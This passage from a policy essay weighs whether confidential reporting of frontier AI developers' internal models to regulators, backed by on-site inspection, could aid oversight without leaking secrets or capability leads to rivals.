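Current disclosure rules pose little risk of exposing a developer's secrets to rivals. Developers need not explain how they trained a model in their summaries of catastrophic risks, and California exempts these summaries from its public records law. However, state officials may share them with the governor, the legislature and federal agencies, and each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

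### Whether a regulator could keep the secret

Proposals for more disclosure would help regulators but could also reveal more to rivals. Charnock and colleagues would have developers report after any significant change in how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. They give priority to four facts:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and what it would do about them
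- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of models on sale
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Rivals would gain little from most of these disclosures. Details of the safeguards might help an attacker, and rivals could guess from the amount of human review how far the developer had automated its research. The comparison with models on sale is the most sensitive, because rivals would learn from it that a new ability was possible.

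If developers published that comparison at the end of every quarter, rivals would learn of a new ability about six weeks after it appeared, on average. Kokotajlo guessed that rivals currently wait three to nine months. If regulators read each report at once and the public got it six months later, rivals would wait about seven and a half months, which would protect most of the lead.

Confidential reporting can work because regulators and rivals need different information. To judge the danger, a regulator has to know what a model can do, what the company uses it for and how well the safeguards work. A rival would most like to know how to train such a model. The developer can leave the training method out of its report, so the regulator mainly has to keep secret that a model with those abilities exists. Thousands of people already work at the leading companies, so telling a few dozen officials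 would add only slightly to the risk of a leak.

Making the scrutiny effective is harder. Kwon and Casper suggest giving regulators the underlying test results and the expertise to assess them. They point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Inspectors who work inside a company don't need to take copies away, so closer scrutiny need not lead to more leaks.

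METR's work suggests that AI developers could accept inspection by outsiders. Its team saw evidence at Anthropic that was not public. Charnock and colleagues note that, for an earlier assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so four competitors were willing to trust the same outsider. But they chose to let METR in, whereas a regulator would need the power to inspect an unwilling developer.

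A regulator might also do more than inspect. Stix and colleagues imagine developers telling the government about their internal models in return for better security and access to energy. But the American government has already forced Anthropic to take a model off the market, and it might also restrict a secret model or want to use it. Confidential reporting could keep a model secret from competitors, but the government would still know about it.
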